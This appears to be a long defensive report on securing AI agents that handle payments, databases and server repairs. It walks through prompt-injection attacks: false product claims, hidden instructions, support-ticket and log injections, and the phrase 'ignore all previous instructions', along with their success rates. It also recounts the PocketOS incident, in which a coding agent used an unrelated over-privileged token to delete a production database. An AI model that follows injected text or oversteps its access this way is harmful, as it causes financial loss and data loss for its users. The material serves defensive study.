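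Confusion about units could raise a limit a hundredfold. The documentation defines the limit per payment in cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. It gives no unit for the total budget, which is 1000.00 in its example. If a developer enters the €4,500 budget as 450000, meaning cents, and the credential provider reads the number as euros, the mandate authorizes €450,000. A trial mandate with a budget of a few euros would reveal the mistake.

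AP2 suits the invoice agent less well because it was built around shopping. Its designers started with cards and list real-time bank transfers as later work, although version 0.2 already outlines how a merchant would confirm money that a buyer sends. The supplier would also have to present its $4,800 invoice as a signed order. A stranger's emailed invoice would then fail the check because the stranger lacks the supplier's key. In the meantime, the company can set the same four limits in its own checkpoint or at its bank, and calculate its largest possible loss with the same formula.

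### What a false premise can do within the limits

An attacker who can't make the agent exceed its limits can still influence how it spends the money. Suppose one of the three suppliers sells the boxes the company needs for €300 a month and a stronger type for €375. Its product page falsely lists the cheaper boxes as discontinued, so the agent orders the stronger ones. After a year the company has spent €4,500, of which €900 was unnecessary.

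Every check passes. The supplier is on the list, each payment is below €500, the total is within the budget and the signatures are genuine. The page makes a false claim but contains no instruction. The merchant's signature doesn't help, because it covers the order but not the claim that led to it.

Some preferences are also hard to express as limits. The documentation describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than $1,000. A credential provider can check the price, but a seller who misdescribes the seats could still sell the agent bad ones within the price limit. The signed records might then make the purchase harder to dispute, because they show that the agent stayed within its user's limits. AP2 leaves the rules for settling disputes to others.

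A tighter mandate limits the purchases an agent can be tricked into making. If the finance manager lists the €300 boxes as the only acceptable product, the merchant's page can't lead the agent to buy the €375 ones. But if the cheaper boxes really do sell out, the agent can't buy a substitute and the warehouse runs out of packaging.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 of the protocol for all kinds of weaknesses and listed 48 threats. They scored each threat for five ways of deploying the protocol, and eight were rated "high" in at least one. Much of the risk comes from material that shapes an order before anyone signs it, such as catalogue data, tool results and messages between agents. The paper's security requirements include enforcing the limits in open mandates, though those limits may not express what the user wanted.

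Aviv and colleagues built their own AP2 deployment because no complete public one existed to test. Their five demonstrations together covered all eight threats rated high. The demonstrations show that the attacks are feasible on that system, but not how common they would be in real shops. The results also depend on choices that AP2 leaves to developers, such as whether agents use MCP and whether they share tools.

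### Tests of product text that steers shopping agents

In January, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) published an early test in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When a product description contained a hidden instruction to favour that product, the agent ranked it first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the instruction, this never happened in ten trials.

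In a second attack, a malicious user tried to make the agent reveal other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. Ten trials are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Debi and colleagues used a single shopping request throughout and tested no defence. They showed that the weakness exists, but not how much it would matter across different products and models.

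A larger study followed in September. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran the software that Google publishes with version 0.2 and assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant. The merchant controlled only its product text and the other data its shop returned. The researchers tested three kinds of attack:

| Attack | What the merchant's text tries to achieve | Model | Successes |
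|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looks up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Branded Whisper | The signed order differs from what the shop displayed, for example in its price, items or payee | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Selection Whisper | The agent chooses a costlier product because of a false claim about the cheaper one | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

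Selection Whisper succeeded in 23.3% of trials on the default model in AP2's sample agent, and that model's successor was more vulnerable to it.

The rates for the first two attacks are high partly because the researchers improved the wording over three rounds. Vault Whisper's rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% to 56%. A real attacker could also keep rewording a product page, so the final rates reasonably estimate what a persistent attacker might achieve against an unprotected agent. They don't indicate how often ordinary product text misleads such an agent.

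Vault Whisper is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. The agent has authority to look up payment methods, and the merchant supplies the customer's name. The lookup happens before there is an order, so no mandate covers it. The attack leaked card details such as the brand and last four digits, but not the number needed to charge the card.

Louck and colleagues tested Branded Whisper on AP2's sample agent for users who are present. Neither of that agent's mandates includes constraints, and AP2's software treats an empty list of constraints as satisfied. AP2's other sample agent, for users who are away, sets a list of payees and a range of amounts. When the user is present, AP2's design relies on them to approve the exact order, but no people took part in the study. The 56% therefore measures how often the agent produced a wrong order, not how often a shopper would have paid for it. A developer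 who copied the tested sample and removed the confirmation step would have neither constraints nor user approval to stop a wrong order.

The researchers also applied AP2's payee and amount limits to purchases that attacks had altered in tests of 27 model versions. The attacks used false factual claims instead of instructions.

| Change to the purchase | Cases | Result with AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
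| Payment redirected to another merchant | 634 | The list of payees rejects all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit set at the requested price rejects all of them |
| Extra item added without changing the total | 597 | The amount limit accepts all of them |
| Costlier product substituted | 567 | A tight limit rejects all of them, but a generous budget doesn't |

AP2 therefore works well against redirected payments and inflated prices, provided that someone fills in the limits. It should also be able to stop the extra items, because its product list requires every item in an order to match an entry the user approved. However, the researchers didn't include that limit in this test.

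### Results on other models

Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on 17 versions of Google's models. It succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials, depending on the version. The larger models were not safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, chose the promoted product in 67.1% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose it in 41.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% (95% interval 0.2% to 6.5%). Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar product, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third option.

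A model can thus learn to treat a merchant's claim as something to verify. A company that chooses its own model could test for this before giving the agent a card. But AP2's owner can't require it of every shopping agent, and the study found no simple predictor of resistance, such as a model's price or maker.

Models resisted false claims less often than they resisted injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an injected instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 trials, but acted on a false claim with the same aim in 9 of 32. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the comparison is only rough. Still, this difference would be expected if developers train models to ignore commands in data, because the false claim contains no command.

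The attack also worked in two agent systems unrelated to AP2. A false claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials in one and 29 of 30 in the other, and neither agent ever made that choice without the claim. The weakness comes from letting a model read a merchant's text and choose on a user's behalf, whatever the payment protocol.

Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same claim from a web page, it recommended the costlier product in all 12 trials. Three other wordings on web pages succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, and the assistant never recommended that product when the page contained no claim. The samples are small, but they suggest that the assistant's filter was stricter with what users entered than with retrieved content, which supplies nearly all of a shopping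 agent's product data.

### The A-VIP defence

The researchers designed A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection) to stop these attacks. It mostly ignores the merchant's wording and checks the customer lookup, the finished order and the extra cost separately.

The agent no longer supplies a customer's email address for the lookup. It passes on its current session number, and software finds the logged-in customer. The agent then receives an expiring token that works once, for one order and one merchant. Text on a product page can't make the agent request somebody else's card because the agent has no way to name another customer. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check at the credential provider would also stop the leak. Their token adds protection against reuse in another purchase.

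For the order, A-VIP saves a copy of the product listing when the shop displays it. Before payment, it checks that:

- each item in the order appeared in the listing at the same price and in the same currency;
- the quantity is no more than the user requested;
- the items add up to the total;
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

These comparisons blocked every type of altered order in the study without rejecting a legitimate one. The researchers wrote both the defence and the test cases, so real shops may produce exceptions they didn't think of. But the rules don't depend on wording, so they are hard to evade by rephrasing. A-VIP's secondary scanner does look for suspicious wording, and it missed 79% of the Branded Whisper texts after two models rewrote them to avoid detection.

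Selection Whisper passes all the order checks because the agent buys a real product at the displayed price from the right merchant. A-VIP rejected none of the 68 successful attacks that the researchers gave it. The signed order can't show whether the cheaper product is really unavailable, because that depends on the merchant's stock.

A-VIP can therefore only flag the purchase. If the user stated no budget, it compares the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the request and asks for confirmation when the chosen one costs more. This check flagged all 68 attacks, but it also interrupted honest purchases. Among 24 requests where the costlier product was the right choice, it asked for confirmation on all 16 without a stated budget and none of the 8 with one.

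The researchers write that a stated budget removes these interruptions without weakening the protection. That is doubtful when the budget is generous. If a user allows €400 and the promoted boxes cost €375 instead of €300, a rule that accepts the budget as permission lets the purchase through without a prompt. The rule also triggers no prompt if the promoted product is the cheapest, and it achieves little if approval fatigue has led the user to click "yes" by habit. To check the claim itself, the agent's software could query the merchant's stock system or a second seller. But a dishonest merchant may control its own stock data, and a second seller may not know what the first has left.

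The researchers reported Vault Whisper to Google before publishing. By their account, Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the fix depended on other software and the attack still worked when they wrote the paper. They reported the product-steering findings separately, and Google was still reviewing them.

### What other payment schemes verify

Coinbase's x402 is a standard for paying for web services in cryptocurrency. A server replies to a request with a price and a wallet address, and the buyer's software signs a transfer of that amount to that address. The signature shows that someone with the wallet's key authorized this payment. Broader limits, such as a monthly budget, have to come from the wallet or another system. AP2 can provide them, since one of its sample programs uses mandates to authorize an x402 payment while the user is away.

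Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, produces a record of what the user authorized. Louck and colleagues describe this record as evidence for settling disputes afterwards, not a way to stop a bad purchase.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, covers both the order and the payment. Its *Changelog* (2025) lists a separate specification for each in the first release. For the payment, the merchant's payment provider issues a token restricted to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The merchant and amount restrictions resemble AP2's payee and amount limits for a single purchase.

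A token or transfer of this kind can stop an agent from paying the wrong merchant or paying too much, but none of the three schemes checks whether a product page is accurate. If a listed supplier falsely claimed that its €300 boxes had sold out, each scheme could still process a correctly authorized €375 payment instead.

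## Databases and infrastructure: limiting what a wrong write can do

A spending limit still holds when a false product page misleads an agent, because the credential provider's software enforces it. Databases and cloud platforms can apply similar limits to a bad call that an earlier checkpoint let through. They can block a write that changes more than one row, keep deleted data for a while, or reject a password for a different environment, even though they usually can't trace the call's arguments to their source.

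### A support ticket that reached a private table

In 2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated how much an agent's database rights matter. They used the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts databases, to connect a coding assistant to a customer's data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks the assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a table of private access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the assistant follows them, the attacker who opened the ticket can read the tokens there.

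Supabase's databases can check permissions row by row so that, for example, customers see only their own tickets. The check did not help here because the assistant connected through `service_role`, an account that is exempt from it. Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass these permissions, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. It also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

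An account with access only to the ticket table would have stopped the attack at its first step, because it could not have read the tokens. A read-only account would have stopped the second step, writing the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode. An agent that can read a secret may have another way to send it out, such as email.

Supabase had also tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous text, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase mainly advises keeping agents away from production data, the live data a business runs on, and giving them a development copy or anonymized records. That suits a programmer building an application, but our invoice agent can't pay real suppliers from anonymized records. It needs access to live data, with much narrower rights.

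### Rights for the invoice agent

A database role is an account with a list of permitted operations. In read-only mode, Supabase's server runs the agent's queries under a role that cannot write, and disables its other tools that make changes. Supabase recommends using this mode and restricting the server to one project. Without that restriction, the server can reach every project in the customer's organization.

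Another method is to make the connection read-only. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that does this before running database commands written by a model, so the database rejects any attempt to insert or delete data. This is much more reliable than instructing the model in the prompt not to write. But if the agent can send several commands at once, it may be able to end the read-only transaction and start one that allows writing. A database role without write permission avoids this problem.

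The invoice agent has to write some data, but it doesn't need unrestricted use of SQL, the language of database commands. A single SQL command could replace every supplier's account number if the agent left out the condition that selects one supplier. A safer option is a stored procedure, a program inside the database that the agent calls by name with a fixed set of arguments. The database can let the agent's role run the procedure without letting it change the underlying tables directly, so stored procedures are a natural way to implement Clark and Wilson's certified programs.

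| Data | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and deliveries | Read those with unpaid invoices | Row-level permissions |
| Supplier names and numbers | Read | Read permission on those columns only |
| Proposed account numbers | Add one proposal at a time | A stored procedure |
| Confirmed account numbers | Nothing, since the payment software reads them | No permission for the agent's role |

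Row-level permissions limit which rows an agent can change, but not which fields within them, so the agent also needs column-level restrictions. Without them, an agent allowed to correct a supplier's address could also change the supplier's account number.

### How storage can erase a label

Suppose the company hasn't yet set up these limits, and the agent writes directly to the supplier record. The table traces an account number from a stranger's email to a payment a month later, with and without an origin column, which stores the number's source and label.

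| Step | Without an origin column | With an origin column |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the number in an email | U | U |
| The agent saves the number | The database stores only the number | The database stores the number, its source and the label U |
| A new run reads the record next month | T, because the company trusts its supplier table | U, because the label came back with the number |
| The agent proposes a payment with a trusted amount | The payment rule allows it | The payment rule denies it |

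The first run's label disappeared, and the second run gave the number the table's label, although nobody had endorsed the number between the runs. *MemLineage* (2026) describes this gap in FIDES, whose labels last for only one run. MemLineage attaches the label to the stored entry, and the paper suggests using the two systems together.

The database should fill in the origin column from labels the orchestrator sends, and the agent's role must not be able to edit the column later. If the origin is missing, the stored label should be U. When the company first adds the column, no existing record will have an origin, so every supplier payment will stop. With 200 suppliers and ten minutes per call-back, checking all the account numbers would take about 33 hours. The finance department could start with the suppliers whose invoices are due first.

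Copies of the data need origin labels too. If a nightly job exports account numbers to a spreadsheet without their origins, an agent that reads the spreadsheet can't tell where they came from. Text is harder to track than account numbers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models paraphrase, combine and rewrite their inputs, which can remove the labels unless the software labels conservatively.

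### Staging, verification and commit

Once access rights are narrower, the database can keep proposed and confirmed account numbers separate in three steps. Suppose our packaging supplier emails to say it has changed banks. The confirmed account ends in 2086 and the proposed one in 4417.

1. **Staging.** The agent calls the procedure for proposing an account. The procedure adds a row to a staging table, a separate table for unconfirmed values. The row contains the supplier, the old and new numbers, the email they came from, the label U and an expiry date. The payment software cannot read this table.
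2. **Verification.** An employee in the finance department makes the usual call-back and types in the number the supplier reads out. The software compares it with the staged number and records the result. The employee can accept or reject the proposal but not edit it.
3. **Commit.** A stored procedure copies the verified number into the supplier record. The agent's role can't run this procedure.

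The commit procedure could look like this:

```
procedure commit_account(proposal):

    lock the proposal and the supplier record

    if the proposal has expired or is already closed:       REJECT
    if finance has not verified this exact number:          REJECT
    if the confirmed account is no longer the old number:   REJECT

    save the old number in the history table
    write the new number, its origin and the verification
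    close the proposal
```

The third check prevents an old proposal from overwriting a more recent change. The procedure runs as one transaction, so the database makes all the changes or none of them. A crash halfway through can't replace the account number without saving the old one.

*PerMIT* uses a similar method for an agent's memory. The system shows an untrusted entry's exact contents for confirmation, then creates a trusted copy and keeps the original, which stays untrusted. The staged row at our company also stays untrusted. If finance later discovers that the call-back reached an impostor, it can trace the confirmed number back to the email.

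If the email was forged, the supplier says by phone that it hasn't changed banks, and finance rejects the proposal. The supplier record still contains the account ending in 2086. Payments should normally continue to that account during the check, because holding them would let anyone delay a supplier's payments by sending an email. If the supplier has closed the account, the bank will usually return the payment.

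The company can also wait two working days after a commit before paying the new account, and notify the supplier through its old contact details. This gives the supplier a chance to report a mistaken verification before any money moves, though some invoices will be paid late.

### Row limits, branches and delayed deletion

Some jobs don't fit a narrow procedure. An employee might ask the agent to correct the country code for 30 suppliers. The database can preview the change by running it inside a transaction, counting the affected rows and rolling it back. If the agent's condition matches 2,140 suppliers and the limit is 50, the software rejects the change. If the count is acceptable, the software runs the same command again and checks the count before committing, because the data may have changed since the preview.

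A row count doesn't show whether the new values are right, and a thief needs to change only one account number. The count may also leave out linked records that the database deletes automatically. Commands that empty or remove a whole table may return no count, so the agent's role shouldn't have permission to use them. A cap on the daily total prevents the agent from getting around the row limit by making many small changes.

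For larger changes, the agent can work in a branch, a separate version of the database where changes don't affect the main one. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) presents a small database with this feature and explains why the alternatives are awkward. Restoring a snapshot replaces the entire database, while copying data into a temporary table means someone has to reconcile the two versions by hand and doesn't cover changes to the database's structure. A branch makes it easy to discard an experiment, but merging it is still a high-impact action and needs its own check.

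Deletion can be delayed, so that the agent's command hides a record immediately and a separate job permanently removes it after, say, 30 days. The agent must not be able to run that job or shorten the delay. The delay protects against mistakes that someone notices in time, but the company keeps data longer than it may want to, including personal data it has promised to erase.

### False log entries in automated repairs

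Companies also use agents to diagnose and repair servers. These agents read telemetry, the records a system produces about its own operation, such as error logs, performance figures and the path of each request. An error log often repeats what a visitor typed, so telemetry can contain untrusted text even though it comes from the company's own software.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, research first released in 2025, used such logs to steer repairs from outside. Their automated attack works as follows:

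1. A program explores the application's public pages and lists the requests a visitor can make.
2. A second program sends faulty requests with the attacker's text in the fields it can change. For example, it asks to follow a user who doesn't exist and puts the text where the username should be.
3. The application records the error, including the text.
4. The burst of errors triggers an alert, which starts the repair agent. In the tests, the threshold was more than 100 errors in 60 seconds.
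5. The agent reads the log and adopts the repair that the text recommends.

The text combines a false explanation with a matching fix. In one example, it attributes the errors to an incompatible web server and recommends an upgrade from a package source that the attacker controls. The agent still pursues its original task of fixing the errors, but the false explanation leads it to the wrong fix.

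Pasquini and colleagues tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each five times for a total of 180 trials. The agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of trials, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1 in the more careful agent design, which reviews its own steps, adopted it in 82.2% of trials.

Ordinary injected instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", failed in all 30 trials (ten versions, three times each) on the combination that was easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those trials. Two commercial or openly available detectors missed all of the false explanations, and a third, from a research group, caught 15%.

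The 90% figure measures how often the agent chose the harmful repair, not how often an attacker broke into a server. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each repair matched the harmful one, and found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked. The two agent models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer one was more resistant, so current models may do better.

A human reviewer might not catch the attack either. The researchers designed the repairs to look plausible, and the agents sometimes made them more convincing by adding correct details, such as the exact version of the company's web server.

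The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes visitors' text before the agent reads the telemetry. During setup, it sends requests containing a unique marker, finds every field where the marker appears, and builds templates that recognize those fields. When the agent requests a log, it replaces each visitor's text with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that several errors involve one user. Employees can read the original logs.

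When the researchers repeated their attacks against this defence, none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it, so removing the text seemed to do little harm, though the test was small. Untrusted text could still get through if the templates didn't catch an unusual log format or if an input field was missed. AIOpsShield doesn't hide the errors themselves, so an attacker could still send thousands of bad requests and mislead an agent that decides how many servers to run.

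### Planning a change and applying it

Another way to stop the attack is to make the agent unable to carry out its own repair. The agent reads the system with a read-only credential and writes a plan listing each proposed change. Ordinary software checks the plan, then applies it with a separate credential that the agent never receives.

In the telemetry attack, a rule that permits only approved package sources would reject the attacker's source. Another repair in the study installed an old program with known security flaws, which a minimum version number would prevent. A third kind of repair weakened a security setting, such as by replacing an encrypted connection with an unencrypted one, and would need its own rule. Changes that no rule covers should wait for a person to review them.

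The software must apply exactly the plan that passed the check, because an agent that can edit the plan afterwards can bypass the check. If the servers have changed since the check, the plan may no longer be safe, and the agent should prepare a new one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a research system for cloud engineering that combines limited permissions with isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of attempts.

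A staged rollout limits the damage from an approved plan that turns out to be wrong. With 40 servers, the software could update two, compare their error rate with the others for half an hour, and continue only if they work normally. If they fail, it restores the previous version. This protects well against accidental faults but poorly against the telemetry attack, because a server with a hidden security flaw may work normally. Breaking into one of the first two servers could be enough for the attacker. Restoring the previous version also may not reverse changes that the new one made to the data.

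### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can destroy data without any outside influence. On 24 April 2026, an agent destroyed the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

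The coding assistant Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the production database. Cursor found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request directly to Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.

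The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation isn't reliable evidence of its earlier reasoning, but this one fits the known facts. Integrity labels would not have prevented the deletion, because no outsider had suggested it. A written rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested also failed to prevent it.

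A token restricted to the test environment would have stopped the call. Crane writes that Railway offered no such restriction. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more access than its task required. A company should also keep production credentials out of any file that an agent can read, since an agent with two tokens can use the more powerful one.

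The two accounts also differ on backups. Crane found only a three-month-old copy and blamed Railway for keeping volume backups on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway eventually recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A useful backup is one that the agent's credentials can't delete and that employees have practised restoring.

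At the time, users could undo a volume deletion made on Railway's website for 48 hours, but a deletion through its API took effect immediately. An employee explained this difference to another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, citing the incident as the reason in its changelog of 1 May (Railway, 2026).

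This change would have let PocketOS reverse the agent's request, though it would not have stopped it. Crane noticed the problem quickly, but a company that closes for the weekend might not notice in time, because a volume deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday disappears permanently at 5 p.m. on Sunday. An immediate alert to someone on duty, or a longer delay before permanent deletion, would solve this problem.

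Similar mistakes have continued. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 confused production with a test environment and destroyed a database. The backups restored only part of the data.

### What undo cannot repair

Backups and delayed deletion can't undo the exposure of data an attacker has already read. After an attack like the Supabase demonstration, a company can cancel the exposed access tokens, but it could do nothing comparable if the table had contained customers' medical details. The agent's read permissions therefore need as much care as its write permissions.

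Correcting a supplier record doesn't recover payments already sent. If a thief's account number stays in the record for five weeks and the company pays €4,000 a week, the thief has €20,000 by the time an employee restores the right number.

A restored backup may also no longer match other systems that have changed since it was made. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, which did not contain its newest customers. The payment company Stripe was still billing them, although their accounts no longer existed in the database. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks, though he wrote this before Railway recovered the missing data. By then, people had already arrived that Saturday to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

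A restored backup can bring back an error that someone has already fixed. *ClawMMU* (2026) examines this problem in agent memory, where restoring an old state can revive permissions that the owner has since revoked. Suppose our finance department removes a thief's account number on Tuesday, and the company restores Monday's backup on Wednesday. The thief's number is then back in the confirmed column. The company should keep a separate list of revoked account numbers and apply it to the restored database before the agent makes another payment.

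## Testing the checkpoints and counting their cost

A useful test of a checkpoint has to count both the harmful calls it lets through and the legitimate work it prevents. A checkpoint that denied every payment would stop every attack, but it would also keep the company from paying its suppliers.

### AgentDojo and the FIDES results

Costa and colleagues used the AgentDojo benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks across its office, travel, banking and messaging settings. Each injection task specifies an attacker's goal. A test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting and places the attacker's text in data the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both.

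The researchers used an attack called Tool Knowledge, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and writes instructions for calling them. They chose it because it was the strongest version of the attack that had worked best against GPT-4o. They ran the attack tests on GPT-4o, measured completed tasks with both GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in 2025.

| Agent design, with GPT-4o | Successful injections without policy checks | Successful injections with policy checks |
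|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 152 | 0 |
| Tool filter | 20 | Not tested |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Variables that the model can never open | 0 | 0 |

The paper says almost all attacks succeeded against the basic planner but doesn't give the number of attempts. Palumbo and colleagues counted 949 task pairs in their own AgentDojo tests. If Costa and colleagues ran the same pairs, 152 successes would be a rate of about 16%.

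Hiding untrusted text in variables prevented most of the injections, but without policy checks FIDES was no safer than the tool filter. The model in FIDES could still open a variable, read the attacker's instructions and follow them. The policy checks stopped the remaining 21 injections.

### What "none" means

The zeros mean that no attack in this suite got the agent to violate the policies the researchers had chosen. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted some successes, including three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and excluded them for one of three reasons:

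- The benchmark counted an attempt as a success. One messaging attack tries to get the agent to invite an outsider, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the invitation tool. It scored a success even when the policy had blocked the call.
- The policy allowed the action. In one travel attack, the agent adds an event without participants to the user's calendar. The policies permitted this because it reveals nothing to anyone else.
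- The attack changed only the agent's text. Another travel attack gets the agent to tell the user that a certain place is gorgeous and worth a visit. The agent makes no forbidden tool call, so the policies don't cover it.

The first exclusion is clearly right, but the other two depend on what the user wants to prevent. An unwanted calendar event is a nuisance, and a false recommendation can cost money if the user acts on it. If our invoice agent tells an employee, "This supplier's new account is verified," the employee may make the payment themselves. FIDES labels such text as untrusted, so the company can display a warning or block it.

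The researchers based the labels on the benchmark's own attacks, so no attack could arrive in a field they had wrongly trusted. This made a good result more likely, and a company has no list of future attacks to label from. The policy for sending money checked only the call's label, so the zeros don't show that FIDES would have stopped a requested payment from going to a false account.

### The tasks that policies blocked

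The table shows the percentage of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Basic planner, no policy | Basic planner, with policy | FIDES, with policy | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

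Under policy, the basic planner's completion rate on banking tasks fell by 61.3 percentage points. Data-dependent tasks, in which the agent must read something before choosing its next step, account for up to 43.8 of those points. If a policy blocked all of these tasks and nothing else, the agent would complete 56.2%. The basic planner fell further because it also read untrusted text in tasks that didn't require it. FIDES recovered 15 points by keeping such text in variables. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of banking tasks, while the basic planner under policy stayed at 37.5%.

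FIDES did worse than the basic planner in travel because many of the travel tools could run in an untrusted context, so the variables brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often used them incorrectly. With o1, the gap narrowed to 68% for FIDES against 75% for the basic planner. The model's mistakes also caused some losses in other settings. In one messaging task, the user had named the channel, but the model unnecessarily fetched the list of channels, which made its context untrusted.

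Completion scores can also overstate what an agent is able to do. The design whose model can never open a variable completed 56.3% of the banking tasks under policy, although only 18.7% of them can be done without reading untrusted data. Costa and colleagues found that the model sometimes guessed. When a user asked for the price of a New Year's gift, it saw one transaction dated 1 January and returned its amount. In another task the right response was to do nothing, so an agent that couldn't read the data passed by doing nothing. A company's own tests should therefore check that the right supplier received the right amount.

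### Results on newer models

Kolluri and colleagues repeated the task measurements in 2026, with models up to GPT-5. With GPT-5 and unlimited human approvals, the basic agent completed 72.3% of all AgentDojo tasks. When it had to obey the label policy without any approvals, it completed 43.4%. FIDES recovered about half of that loss, and PRUDENTIA recovered all of it. The researchers assumed that no attacks would succeed and didn't measure them, so this was not a new security test.

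A new attack test on AgentDojo might reveal little about a checkpoint, because some newer models resist AgentDojo's attacks anyway. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injection tests, reports that AgentDojo attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. If the model ignores nearly every attack, the checkpoint has almost nothing to block, and a broken checkpoint could score the same as a working one.

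### Whether better models make checkpoints unnecessary

These results support the objection that, if developers can train models to ignore injected instructions, companies might not need checkpoints that block half of their agents' banking tasks.

The newest models make this a serious argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Training also offers some protection against attacks that tool policies can't stop, such as text that only changes the agent's recommendation.

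Average rates can understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds. OpenAI's average for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%, but in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the 20.0% figure and the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the table below. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

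| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), using a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

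The attack success rate also depends on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed. A company can't assume that a rate measured on coding tasks will apply to an agent that clicks through a bank's website.

OpenAI's figure may overstate how well Astra resists an attacker with a different style, because the company uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to run this test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that the percentages measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

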